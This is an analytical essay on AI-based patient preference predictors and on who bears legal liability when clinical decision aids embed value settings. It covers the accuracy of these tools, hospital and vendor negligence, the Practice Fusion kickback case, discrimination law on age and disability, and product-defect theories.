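Two bioethicists, Annette Rid and David Wendler, proposed a Patient Preference Predictor that would take over the surrogate's task of guessing what a patient would want. It would use survey answers from people of the same age, sex and background to predict the patient's most likely choice. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working version based on machine learning. Its developers used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation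 (CPR) if their heart stopped. They built one model from demographic data, another from information that health records would probably contain, and a third from more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

Language models have reached a similar level. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five of a person's earlier answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Random guessing would get 50% if each question had two options. Reed and Ozdemir ran a similar test in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* on 50 synthetic patients constructed from real people's choices. The use of synthetic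 patients is a reason not to treat such figures as results from a hospital ward.

The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, would be more ambitious. Its proponents want to fine-tune a language model on one person's emails, messages, medical records and other writings, so it could answer roughly as that person would. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), that they have not yet completed and formally tested a prototype. They point instead to the Swiss predictor, which used survey answers rather than anyone's writings, and to a study that simulated 1,052 people from long interviews.

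Earp and colleagues say that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the 85% in the interview study is a fraction of the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that reaches 85% of that rate matches their answers only 68% of the time, which is about as accurate as the surrogates.

The closest system to a working P4 is ACPAgent, which Sim and colleagues built in Singapore and tested on 15 people aged 40 or over. It ran on GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Participants entered the activities and care goals that mattered to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how they would trade a longer life against pain and against cost. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live. In each, they decided whether they would want CPR before seeing what ACPAgent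 recommended for them. Their ratings, decisions and comments went into the prompt for the next scenario.

Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). The NUS Medicine page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, about a related project at the National University of Singapore, gives the same percentage for "an early prototype". But only 56 of the recommendations (75%) matched what participants had already chosen. In the other nine decisions where they agreed, participants had chosen the opposite and then accepted the recommendation after reading it. Giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 decisions, almost as many as the personalised system. This comparison slightly favours the popular answers, because they come from the same 15 people, but it leaves little evidence that personalisation helped.

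### Objections to the P4

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the system fails whether or not the patient's writings reveal what she wanted. She imagines a woman with brain damage after a car crash who might survive on life support but would be completely paralysed. If the woman recently wrote to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse, the family should read that message with its date and context, because a model fine-tuned on her words would lose the context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model relies on patterns from its general training, yet its answer looks just as personal. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* points out that young people in accidents may never have expressed a preference.

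Mixed evidence is more realistic, and Marchegiani thinks a P4 could do the most damage in such cases. Suppose the woman belonged for years to a church that opposes withdrawing life support, but had recently begun to doubt its teaching and told only a friend. Her older statements outnumber the newer ones, so a fine-tuned model would probably repeat the older view. Marchegiani proposes a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever, which would find relevant statements for and against treatment and show them word for word with their dates and sources. This raises a serious privacy problem, because a family searching someone's messages for opinions about ventilators may also find evidence of an affair.

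Earp and colleagues wrote before Marchegiani's article appeared, but some of their replies to other critics apply. They expect a P4 to produce reasons that people can check, such as an old email in which the patient pitied a friend's father who could no longer communicate after a stroke. Marchegiani answers that nobody can currently trace a fine-tuned model's output back to a particular email with any confidence. She seems right about that. Her dilemma is less convincing when a patient left dozens of small clues but no clear statement, because someone would still have to combine them, and a good model might do that better than an exhausted relative. A tool could also retrieve the clues first and then have a model weigh them in front of the family, which would keep most of the transparency.

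Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate P4. The philosopher Marco Annoni, whose argument Marchegiani discusses, holds that respecting a patient's autonomy means respecting choices she actually made, not just giving her the outcome she would have liked. Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 would at least draw on her own words, and that the realistic alternative is often a surrogate's guess. That is a good argument for using a P4 as evidence, but it doesn't make the prediction a decision by the patient.

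Timing is another problem. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that predictors ignore the clinical setting, changes over time and the patient's relationships, and it examines how a model could support urgent decisions after a severe brain injury. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could include data from the patient's last few weeks, while the patient's directive might be many years old. Recent data would help only if she had thought about the situation she is now in. In Sim and colleagues' study, 9 of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference between scenarios within a single workshop.

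It is also unclear what would count as a correct prediction. Someone terrified of needles might refuse an injection she would otherwise want. Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should follow her deeper values and ignore the fear. Her family could then hear a prediction that contradicts what she would have said, and the developers would have had to decide which of her preferences count as deep.

### Who answers if the prediction is wrong?

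Suppose a P4 predicts that a patient would refuse CPR, her son relies on it, and she dies. Her daughter is sure their mother would have wanted CPR and sues. The daughter first has to prove that the prediction was wrong, and nobody can ask the patient. A letter or a later directive might settle it, but people often use a P4 because they have no such evidence. No court appears to have dealt with a preference predictor, so everything that follows about liability is inference.

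Georgia's Act gives the son some protection as his mother's agent if he acts in good faith, with due care for her benefit and in accordance with her directive. Other states have their own rules. He would probably qualify if he compared the prediction with what he knows about her, but might not if he had heard her change her mind and used the old prediction anyway. Critics of the P4 worry that relatives will feel they have to justify any departure from its prediction. Earp and colleagues would let families decline to use the P4, and want hospital policies to make the human decision-makers ultimately responsible. Such a policy could leave a frightened relative responsible for following a prediction he didn't feel able to reject.

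If the directive resembles Stephenson's, the son must also decide whether a prediction counts as a wish that is "known" to him. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, raised this problem in 2014 about the population-based predictor. She thought US law could accommodate the predictor, but found it unclear whether courts would treat its output as evidence of the patient's own preferences or of what a reasonable person like the patient would want. If courts treated it only as evidence of what a reasonable person would want, the son would have to decide in his mother's best interest and could use the prediction as background. Marchegiani's search tool has a legal advantage here, because an email in the mother's own words would have a much better claim to be a known wish.

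The clinician's legal position depends on whether she relied on the patient's agent or on the P4. If she follows the son's decision in good faith, Georgia's Act protects her even if the P4's prediction misled him. If she follows the P4 without consulting an available agent, she is in much the same position as Catalano. Even an accurate prediction wouldn't give her immunity, because she would not have relied on the agent. If the patient has no surrogate, a court would probably ask whether competent doctors would have trusted the system for a decision of this kind. A predictor that is wrong three times in ten would be a weak basis for letting someone die, unless other evidence supported the same decision.

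A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence, and Alicea sued her hospital on that basis. With a P4, the hospital may also choose how sure the system must be before staff act on its prediction, and that threshold is itself a value setting. If a patient considers an unwanted death four times as bad as unwanted survival, staff should withhold CPR only when the probability that she would refuse it is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. For a patient with the opposite ratio, the threshold is 20%. Since courts have been reluctant to compensate families for unwanted life, a hospital has a legal reason to set the threshold high for everyone. Decisions could then reflect the hospital's priorities even if its P4 predicted each patient's wishes accurately.

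A claim against the developer would be difficult if the model was fine-tuned, because its answer is hard to trace to the text it was trained on. An expert could at least show that a retrieval tool missed or misquoted a message. Whether such a mistake makes the software a defective product is a separate question, as is whether the FDA would regulate a predictor that families use themselves.

The patient may have configured the P4 herself, by choosing which writings it used or by rating how much pain she would accept for a longer life. She can't owe herself compensation, but a defendant could argue that the P4 did what she asked. That argument would be strong if she had signed a directive telling her agent to follow the P4, but weak if she had only moved a slider years earlier. The formal requirements for a directive are meant to show that the patient understood what she was doing.

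Earp and colleagues welcome a proposal that would avoid much of this uncertainty. The P4 would draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, and she would correct and sign it. Her family and doctors could then rely on her own decision under existing law, and Annoni's objection would be much weaker. She would have to read the draft critically, though. In 19 cases, ACPAgent recommended the opposite of what participants had chosen, and in nine of those they switched to its answer.

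## Is whoever chose the values liable?

In the bed example, the hospital chose values for everybody when it set the aid to copy a senior colleague who counts life-years, whereas a patient who signs an advance directive chooses for herself. B died, and the clinician who followed the aid was probably not negligent, so B's family has good reason to ask whether whoever chose the setting is liable. The American Medical Association thinks hospitals and developers have responsibilities of their own for clinical AI, as Vaidya reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). A court would have to base those responsibilities on existing law. No court appears to have considered a chosen value setting, so what follows about such settings is inference.

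### Hospitals

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but courts often hold the hospital liable for their negligence too if it led patients to think the doctors were its staff, as emergency departments tend to do.

Vicarious liability requires a negligent individual, and the clinician may not have been negligent if the option they chose was acceptable. B's family might find that someone else at the hospital was. Mello and Guha describe *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, in which a human error in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a lethal dose of morphine. The claim named physicians, a technician and the clinic. Suppose the hospital had decided to count no more than 15 further years of life for any patient,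 which gives the bed to B, but a technician typed 20, which gives it to A. B's family would have a strong claim without anyone having to decide whether life-years should count.

Hospitals also owe patients duties of their own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old broke his leg, the cast cut off his circulation, and he lost the leg below the knee. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital because a jury could find that its nurses had not checked the leg often enough or that it should have required a second opinion. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court listed four such duties: a hospital must take reasonable care to keep its facilities and equipment safe, to select competent doctors, to oversee the care they give, and to adopt and enforce adequate policies. The patient has to show that the hospital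 knew, or should have known, about the problem. Other states define this "corporate negligence" differently, and some do not recognise it.

A decision aid could fall under the duty about equipment, and a value setting looks much like a policy. The easiest claims would concern hospitals that never found out how the aid they installed weighs values. For example, a language model might give patients' autonomy far less weight than doctors do. A hospital could discover this by running a few dozen test cases before buying the model. Monitoring also matters, but yearly totals are a poor way to do it. If an aid gives no weight to anyone over 70, the hospital would learn more by reviewing cases in which the aid turned away a patient with much more to gain than the one it selected.

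It is harder to sue a hospital that understood the setting it chose. If responsible hospitals disagree about whether to prioritise lives or life-years, choosing either is probably not negligent. But a hospital has months to consider a question that a clinician may have to answer at 3 a.m., so a court could reasonably expect more of the hospital. It might ask whether the hospital considered the alternatives, tested the setting on difficult cases and told its staff what the setting was. Even if the hospital had not done these things, B's family would have to prove that a more careful process would have led to a different setting, and a careful hospital might still have chosen life-years.

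The type of claim could also matter. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Mello and Guha explain that the plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software managed administrative functions. B's family might argue that allocating beds is administrative too. If a court agreed, the hospital could lose some of the deference that malpractice law gives to medical opinion, and a jury would decide whether the choice was reasonable. The hospital would answer that triage is a medical judgment. Since its aid relies on survival estimates, that seems the better argument about the recommendation in a particular case, but it is less convincing about the decision to count life-years in every case.

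Public hospitals may have a further defence. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets patients sue the US government for negligence at veterans' hospitals, excludes "discretionary functions". In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that this exclusion protects judgments based on public policy. It usually doesn't cover a doctor's ordinary treatment decisions, but it arguably covers a formal policy decision to save the most life-years. A federal hospital would therefore have a better chance of immunity if it openly treated its setting as a policy. English judges have also been reluctant to second-guess rationing. In *R v Cambridge Health Authority, ex parte B* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to make an authority pay for further treatment of a ten-year-old girl with leukaemia, because a court could not judge how best to spend a limited budget. That case was a challenge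 to the decision's lawfulness, though, rather than a claim for compensation.

### Approval by an ethics committee

Hospital ethics committees usually include doctors and nurses, and often a lawyer, a chaplain or a member of the public. If such a committee approved the life-years setting, the hospital could show that it had considered the question, heard objections and had reasons for its choice. That should help against a claim that it adopted the setting carelessly.

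Committee approval doesn't guarantee immunity, however. Some states protect committee members from personal liability for advice they give in good faith, but this doesn't necessarily protect the hospital. A committee's vote also doesn't prove that the medical profession accepts a practice. Under the *Jones* test for two schools of thought, the chaplain's support would be irrelevant. And a committee that approved using life-years in general may not have considered that a 69-year-old could lose the bed to someone who would gain almost nothing from it.

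The minutes could even harm the hospital, because they show that it knew what the setting did, which the family would otherwise have to prove. If they record that the committee wanted "younger patients first", they are also evidence of deliberate age discrimination. Some states keep certain committee records confidential, but a hospital that withholds the minutes can hardly rely on them as evidence of its care. On balance, committee review probably helps a hospital whose reasons would sound acceptable in court, particularly if the committee tested the setting on specific patients and recorded who disagreed.

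### The colleague whose values the aid copies

The senior colleague never met B, and in malpractice law a doctor's duty normally comes from a relationship with a patient. Courts have been careful not to create a duty whenever doctors talk to each other. In *Reynolds v. Decatur Memorial Hospital* (1996), a paediatrician telephoned a specialist about a two-year-old whose spinal injury nobody had yet recognised. The child became quadriplegic. An Illinois appeal court held that the specialist owed the child no duty, having only given a colleague an informal opinion. The court worried that doctors would otherwise stop helping one another.

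*Warren v. Dinter* (2019) shows the limits of that rule. A nurse practitioner in Minnesota thought Susan Warren needed to go to hospital and phoned Richard Dinter, the doctor who handled admissions. According to the nurse practitioner, he said Warren did not need admission. Warren died of sepsis three days later. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a doctor can owe a duty without a doctor-patient relationship if it is foreseeable that someone will rely on his advice and that a patient will suffer if the advice is careless. The court distinguished Dinter's role from an informal consultation because he was deciding whether the hospital would admit her.

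The senior colleague's liability depends on what she knew. If the hospital simply trained the aid on her old decisions, she advised nobody and almost certainly owed B nothing. If she answered test cases knowing that the hospital would use her answers to allocate beds, she is closer to Dinter, because she could foresee that others would rely on them when deciding whom to admit. But Dinter heard about one patient's symptoms and gave an opinion on them, whereas the colleague said what she thought mattered in general and somebody else applied it to B.

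Guideline writers are a better comparison in that respect, because they also write for patients they will never meet. Courts have rarely held them liable. The main exception is *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, when the association had not recommended a test that might have excluded infected donors. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed him a duty, largely because blood banks generally did what it recommended, and upheld a verdict that made it 30% responsible. A California appeal court refused to recognise the same duty in 1999.

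The colleague has no such influence over medicine as a whole, but she may have more inside her own hospital, because an aid that copies her can affect every patient's care there, including on nights when she isn't working. Guideline authors also publish their reasons, which lets doctors disagree with them, whereas the clinician on duty may not know whose values the aid copies.

Even if she owed a duty, B's family would have to show that she was careless. Clicking through the test cases without reading them would be careless, and staying silent after she learned that the aid misrepresented her might be, but preferring life-years is not. If she told the hospital that she had changed her mind and it kept the old setting, the hospital would be mainly at fault. It would probably also be vicariously liable for her own mistakes, because she is its employee. A colleague from another hospital has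 no such protection, and would be wise to ask for a written promise to cover her costs before agreeing to take part.

### Vendors and indemnity clauses

Some vendors choose the values before the hospital sees the product. B's family could argue that such a vendor was negligent in choosing the setting or in explaining it. Product law determines whether the vendor is also strictly liable, meaning liable even if it was not careless.

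Courts have reached different results on negligence claims against developers. In *Sampson*, the heart-screening case, the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer. The developer's licence gave physicians the final decision, and the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. Mello and Guha found other cases in which courts let such claims go ahead. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs alleged that a badly designed screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled a medication when they had not, and the court let the claim go ahead.

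*Lowe* suggests that a vendor with preset values would be most exposed to liability if it didn't display them. If the screen shows only "Recommended: Patient A", a clinician who wants to save the most lives may assume that the aid is set to do the same. If it is actually set to save the most life-years, the family could say that the vendor misled her, just as the drug software allegedly misled its users. A vendor that displayed "set to save the most life-years" next to the recommendation could cite *Sampson*, because the clinician would have had the information she needed to make the final decision.

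A vendor's contract with the hospital may decide who eventually pays. An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. They also recommend minimum insurance requirements, because an indemnity from a company without money is worthless. Their suggested division works well for mistakes, but less well for values:

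| Why B did not get the bed | Who would probably pay under such a clause |
|---|---|
| The model underestimated B's chance of survival | The developer |
| Hospital staff entered the wrong ceiling on life-years | The hospital |
| The hospital deliberately chose the life-years setting | Probably the hospital, if the clause treats this as deployment |
| The vendor preset life-years and the hospital never changed it | Unclear: the output contains no error and the hospital has not misused anything |

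The situation in the last row could lead to a long dispute between two insurers. A hospital can avoid this with a contract that names the value setting, states who chose it and requires notice before an update changes it. In 2024 Mello and Guha thought hospitals were in a strong position to negotiate, because many developers wanted their business and their data. A small clinic may have to accept the vendor's terms, which might make it liable for everything the aid recommends.

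An indemnity clause doesn't bind the patient, so B's family can still sue the hospital and win, leaving the hospital to recover the money from the vendor. The main risk to the family is indirect, because a vendor that knows the hospital will pay has less reason to choose its preset values carefully.

### Practice Fusion

The best-known case of a company being punished for putting someone else's priorities into a clinical tool involved kickbacks, not negligence. Practice Fusion made software that doctors used to keep patients' records and that displayed alerts recommending care. According to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), the company asked an opioid maker for money and received nearly $1 million to create an alert that would prompt doctors to prescribe extended-release opioids.

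This was part of a wider business. Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations* reports that drug companies paid to sponsor alerts and helped set the criteria for when doctors would see them, and that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Sponsors sometimes drafted the wording. DocWire News' *Electronic Health Records Company Practice Fusion Inc. to Pay $145 Million* adds that doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing such alerts between 2014 and 2019.

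On 27 January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million in the department's first criminal action against a records vendor. Awesome Capital (2020) divides the sum into a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the forfeiture of nearly $1 million in proceeds, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims, most of it for the federal government. Practice Fusion admitted taking the opioid maker's money for the alerts and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors don't pursue the charges as long as the company keeps its promises. Constantine Cannon (2020) notes that those promises included compliance policies and monitoring. The settlement called the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X". In November 2020 Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

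Bricker's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement* explains that the case rested mainly on two laws. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully take or offer anything of value in return for recommending goods or services that a federal health programme pays for. The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly causes a false bill. A bill that results from a kickback counts as false, so if a drug maker pays for an alert, a doctor follows it, and a pharmacy bills Medicare for the opioid, the vendor that displayed the alert has helped cause a false claim. The civil case also covered Practice Fusion's misrepresentation of what its software could do.

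Neither law would apply to the hospital that set its aid to life-years. Nobody paid the hospital to recommend anything, so there was no kickback. The government would have to show that the bill for A's bed was false for another reason, such as that the care was unnecessary, but A plainly needed the bed. Courts disagree about whether a medical opinion can be false merely because another doctor disputes it. A federal appeal court in Atlanta said no in *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), and one in Philadelphia took a broader view of falsity the next year. But doctors in those cases disagreed about whether patients qualified for care under the programme's rules, and a sincere preference for one acceptable option over another is a much weaker basis for a fraud claim.

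Money could also influence an aid less obviously. If a device maker pays the senior colleague consulting fees, and the hospital then copies her liking for its device, the payments are a kickback only if at least one purpose was to obtain her recommendation. An aid could therefore reflect a preference shaped by payments without anyone at the hospital having committed a crime. The Anti-Kickback Statute covers payments meant to induce business, so it fits badly when an insurer tunes an aid to recommend fewer scans. A patient might still sue the insurer. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a state programme approved a shorter hospital stay than a doctor had requested, and the patient later lost her leg. Her suit failed because her doctors had decided to discharge her and had not protested, but the court said that insurers can be liable when defects in their cost controls lead to inappropriate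 medical decisions. To use that reasoning, a patient would have to show that waiting for a scan was inappropriate, but waiting is an appropriate option when the decision depends on values.

Until recently, disclosure rules gave hospitals some help in identifying an alert's sponsor. Before 2025, federally certified software already had to show who had developed and funded an alert, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). In January 2025 this became part of a list of 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its intended use and known risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes the list. The rule generally takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December, and some changes follow on 1 January 2027, according to the ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and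 Interoperability* (2026). Taking a secret payment remains illegal, but a hospital that wants to know who paid for an alert will have to ask for that information in its contract.

### Limits from discrimination law

Discrimination law can forbid a choice even when enough doctors accept it for negligence law to allow it. The broadest American rule is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It covers nearly every US hospital, but usually doesn't cover a vendor unless the vendor receives such money itself.

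A 2024 rule under Section 1557, set out in the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), bars a hospital from discriminating through a "patient care decision support tool". The hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use variables that measure age, disability or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The definition covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* points out that this includes paper flowcharts for triage. So the rule still applies if a hospital puts its value setting on paper, or if the vendor chose the setting. If one funded organisation controls another, such as a hospital chain that imposes a setting on its local hospitals, the government can order either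 or both to correct the discrimination.

The duties to look for such tools and reduce the risk have applied since 1 May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court struck out only the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. Compliance is about to become harder, because HTI-5 removes a list that also showed hospitals whether a tool used certain demographic data.

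#### Age and the life-years setting

An aid that counts life-years almost has to use age, since age is the main reason A is expected to live 40 more years and B only 10. B can fairly say that being 71 decided the outcome, because a patient with the same survival figures who was expected to live another 23 years would have received the bed (0.35 × 23 = 8.05, just above A's 8).

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bans age discrimination in federally funded programmes but has wide exceptions, and a court would probably apply them under Section 1557 too, because Section 1557 borrows its ban on age discrimination from that Act. HHS's regulations let a hospital use age as a stand-in for something else under four conditions:

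- Age measures or approximates another characteristic, here the remaining years of life.
- The hospital needs to measure that characteristic for the programme to operate normally, or to achieve an objective that a statute sets out.
- Age is a reasonable way to measure it.
- Measuring it directly for each person is impractical.

The hospital meets the first condition and can make a good case on the last two, but the second is difficult. An intensive-care unit can operate normally by prioritising the patients it is most likely to save, and few statutes require hospitals to maximise life-years. The hospital could argue that remaining life is a "reasonable factor other than age", which the Act also allows, but the regulations again require a direct and substantial link to the programme's normal operation or statutory objectives. An aid that used age only to improve its survival estimates would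 be legally much safer, because every intensive-care unit needs those estimates.

Federal officials took a similar view early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 HHS's Office for Civil Rights warned hospitals not to ration care by judging a person's worth from age or disability. It then settled complaints about several state plans. In April, Alabama withdrew a 2010 ventilator plan that allegedly let hospitals turn people away because of an intellectual disability or age, and Pennsylvania revised its plan. Tennessee followed in June and Utah in August. Utah's revised plan stopped hospitals from considering long-term life expectancy, which is what the life-years setting counts. The settlements are the closest thing to an official opinion on that setting, and they are unfavourable to it. But they were voluntary, so they do not bind courts or other hospitals.

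#### Disability

Suppose a third patient, C, is 34 like A but has B's survival figures, so the bed would raise her chance of survival by 0.35. A disability limits her to 20 further years of life. The life-years setting gives her a score of 7, and the bed goes to A, who scores 8. Without the disability, she would have 40 further years, score 14 and get the bed.

Two provisions of HHS's 2024 disability rule, under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, apply to such cases. Section 84.56 prohibits denying treatment out of bias or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. Section 84.57 prohibits using a tool to deny someone care if the tool, even a licensed one, discounts the value of extending life because of disability. It is aimed at measures like quality-adjusted life-years. If C would live another 40 years but the aid counted each year as half a year because she uses a wheelchair,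 she would again score 7, and the hospital would almost certainly have broken the rule.

The plain life-years setting is a less clear case. It counts each of C's years in full, but the estimate of how many she has left is lower, so a hospital could say that it has discounted nothing. C could reply under a different provision, which bans unnecessary criteria that tend to screen out disabled people. A workable lives setting exists, which suggests that the life-years criterion is unnecessary. Her reply seems stronger, especially if the aid took her life expectancy from a general table for her diagnosis instead of an assessment of her own health.

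These provisions survived a lawsuit in which Texas and other states originally asked a court to strike down the whole disability rule. The states settled with HHS in September 2026. In their *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), Texas and HHS asked the court to vacate only provisions about serving disabled people in the most integrated setting, as opposed to institutions. Sections 84.56 and 84.57 are not among them. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) reports that the court granted the motion on 23 September and notes that Section 504 itself is unchanged. The National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration's Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026) criticises a further HHS rule, which concerns gender dysphoria.

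#### Moral desert

A setting that favours patients who behaved well is in almost the opposite legal position. A clinician who followed it in the thief's case would probably be negligent, but discrimination law alone would not help the thief, because being a thief is not a protected characteristic.

It would help some other people whom such a setting ranks low. Someone who took an overdose during severe depression may look "to blame" for his condition, and so may a patient whose liver has failed after years of alcohol addiction. Depression and addiction can both be disabilities. Section 504 generally doesn't protect people who currently use illegal drugs, but Congress made an exception for health services, so a hospital can't turn such a patient away because of the drug use if he is otherwise entitled to care. A hospital would have to stop the aid from treating symptoms of an illness as bad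 behaviour, and a prompt probably couldn't do this reliably.

Race is a harder case. An aid that used criminal records as a sign of bad character could disadvantage Black patients without anyone intending it. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for such unintended effects under its rules for Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. It will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent. The effect on the decision-aid rule is uncertain. The ban on discrimination and the duty to look for tools that measure race both remain, but a criminal record does not measure race in the ordinary sense.

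#### England and Germany

Under English law, the hospital would have to justify the life-years setting. The Equality Act 2010 allows a service provider to treat adults differently by age if this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Saving more years of life may well be a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about whether a rule that depends less on age would save nearly as many.

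Germany went further for a time. Its Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the legislature had to protect disabled people in triage, and a 2022 law let doctors consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival when an epidemic made intensive care scarce. The life-years setting would have been unlawful during such a shortage. The court struck the law down in 2025 because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it, not because of its criterion.

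#### Remedies

The American rules are more useful for changing a setting than for compensating anyone. The Office for Civil Rights can order a hospital to take remedial action and can ultimately seek to cut off its federal money. C could sue for damages if the hospital had discriminated intentionally, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) that damages for emotional distress are not available under these laws. Under the Age Discrimination Act, private claimants can obtain only their legal costs and a court order to stop the discrimination. B's family might therefore force the hospital to abandon the life-years setting but receive no compensation for B's death.

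## Can a value setting make the software a defective product?

Discrimination law might force the hospital to drop the life-years setting, but B's family also wants compensation. A product liability claim against the vendor could provide it if the family can show that the aid was defective. No court appears to have decided whether a value setting can be a defect, so applying product liability law to one is an inference.

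### Three kinds of defect

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but most states recognise the three kinds of defect that the American Law Institute defined in a 1998 restatement:

- Manufacturing defect: the product departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care.
- Design defect: the product matches its design, but the design is not reasonably safe.
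- Warning defect: better instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test compares the design's dangers with its benefits. According to Mello and Guha, most states also require a patient who sues a manufacturer to show that a reasonable, safer alternative design existed and that the injury was foreseeable.

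### When the aid departs from its setting

Suppose the hospital chose to save the most lives, but a software fault made the aid rank patients by life-years, and A got the bed. The aid departed from its intended design, which fits the definition of a manufacturing defect. But a manufacturing defect may affect only one item in a batch, such as a cracked bottle, while a programming fault is usually in every copy. A court might therefore call the fault a design defect and expect the family to explain how the vendor should have written the code. A fault in one installation, such as a corrupted settings file, is closer to a manufacturing defect.

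Either way, the family needs to identify a specific flaw in the software. Mello and Guha report that claimants often lose because they point only to the software's failure. If the aid uses explicit arithmetic, an expert can look for the line of code that reads the wrong setting, but a language model may have no such line. If the hospital tells the model to treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the model acts as if a miss were only three times as bad, the vendor may reply that it promised only a model that usually follows instructions. A published figure for how closely the model follows its setting would weaken that reply.

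In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello expects a poor but opaque model to attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that people can understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque one caused the harm. This gives vendors an incentive to keep their priorities hidden, since writing them as visible weights makes a product easier to sue over as well as easier to check.

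### When the aid follows a harmful setting

If the aid counted life-years by design, the family has to argue that the design was defective. The consumer expectation test is unlikely to help them much. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited it to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Most people have no experience of software that allocates intensive-care beds, and A's relatives would expect something different from what B's relatives would. A setting that almost everyone would reject, such as one that ranks patients by how well they have behaved, might still fail the test.

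The risk-utility test is easy to apply to a saw without a guard. A guard costs some money and convenience, and it saves fingers. For the bed, the obvious alternative design is the lives setting, but that would take the bed away from A:

| Effect of changing the setting from life-years to lives | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | −0.20 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| Expected life-years | −8 | +3.5 | −4.5 |

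The restatement's comments rule out an alternative that prevents the claimant's injury but introduces "other dangers of equal or greater magnitude". Measured by survival, the danger to A is smaller than the danger that B avoids, so the lives setting qualifies as a safer design. Measured by life-years, it doesn't qualify, because A loses more than twice what B gains. A court has to choose a unit of harm before it can apply the test, and the family and the vendor disagree about which unit to use.

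If the hospital had chosen the lives setting and A had died, A's family could make the same argument with life-years as the unit. The burden of proof might then decide both cases, because no evidence can show which unit is right. In most states the family has the burden and would lose. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the burden shifts to the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In theory, a vendor there could be liable whichever setting the hospital chose.

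Car makers faced a milder version of this problem in the 1990s. Early air bags inflated hard enough to protect adults who weren't wearing seat belts, and the force killed some children. Engineers eventually built air bags that adjust to the person in the seat. The aid's makers have no similar fix, because changing the software can't create a second bed.

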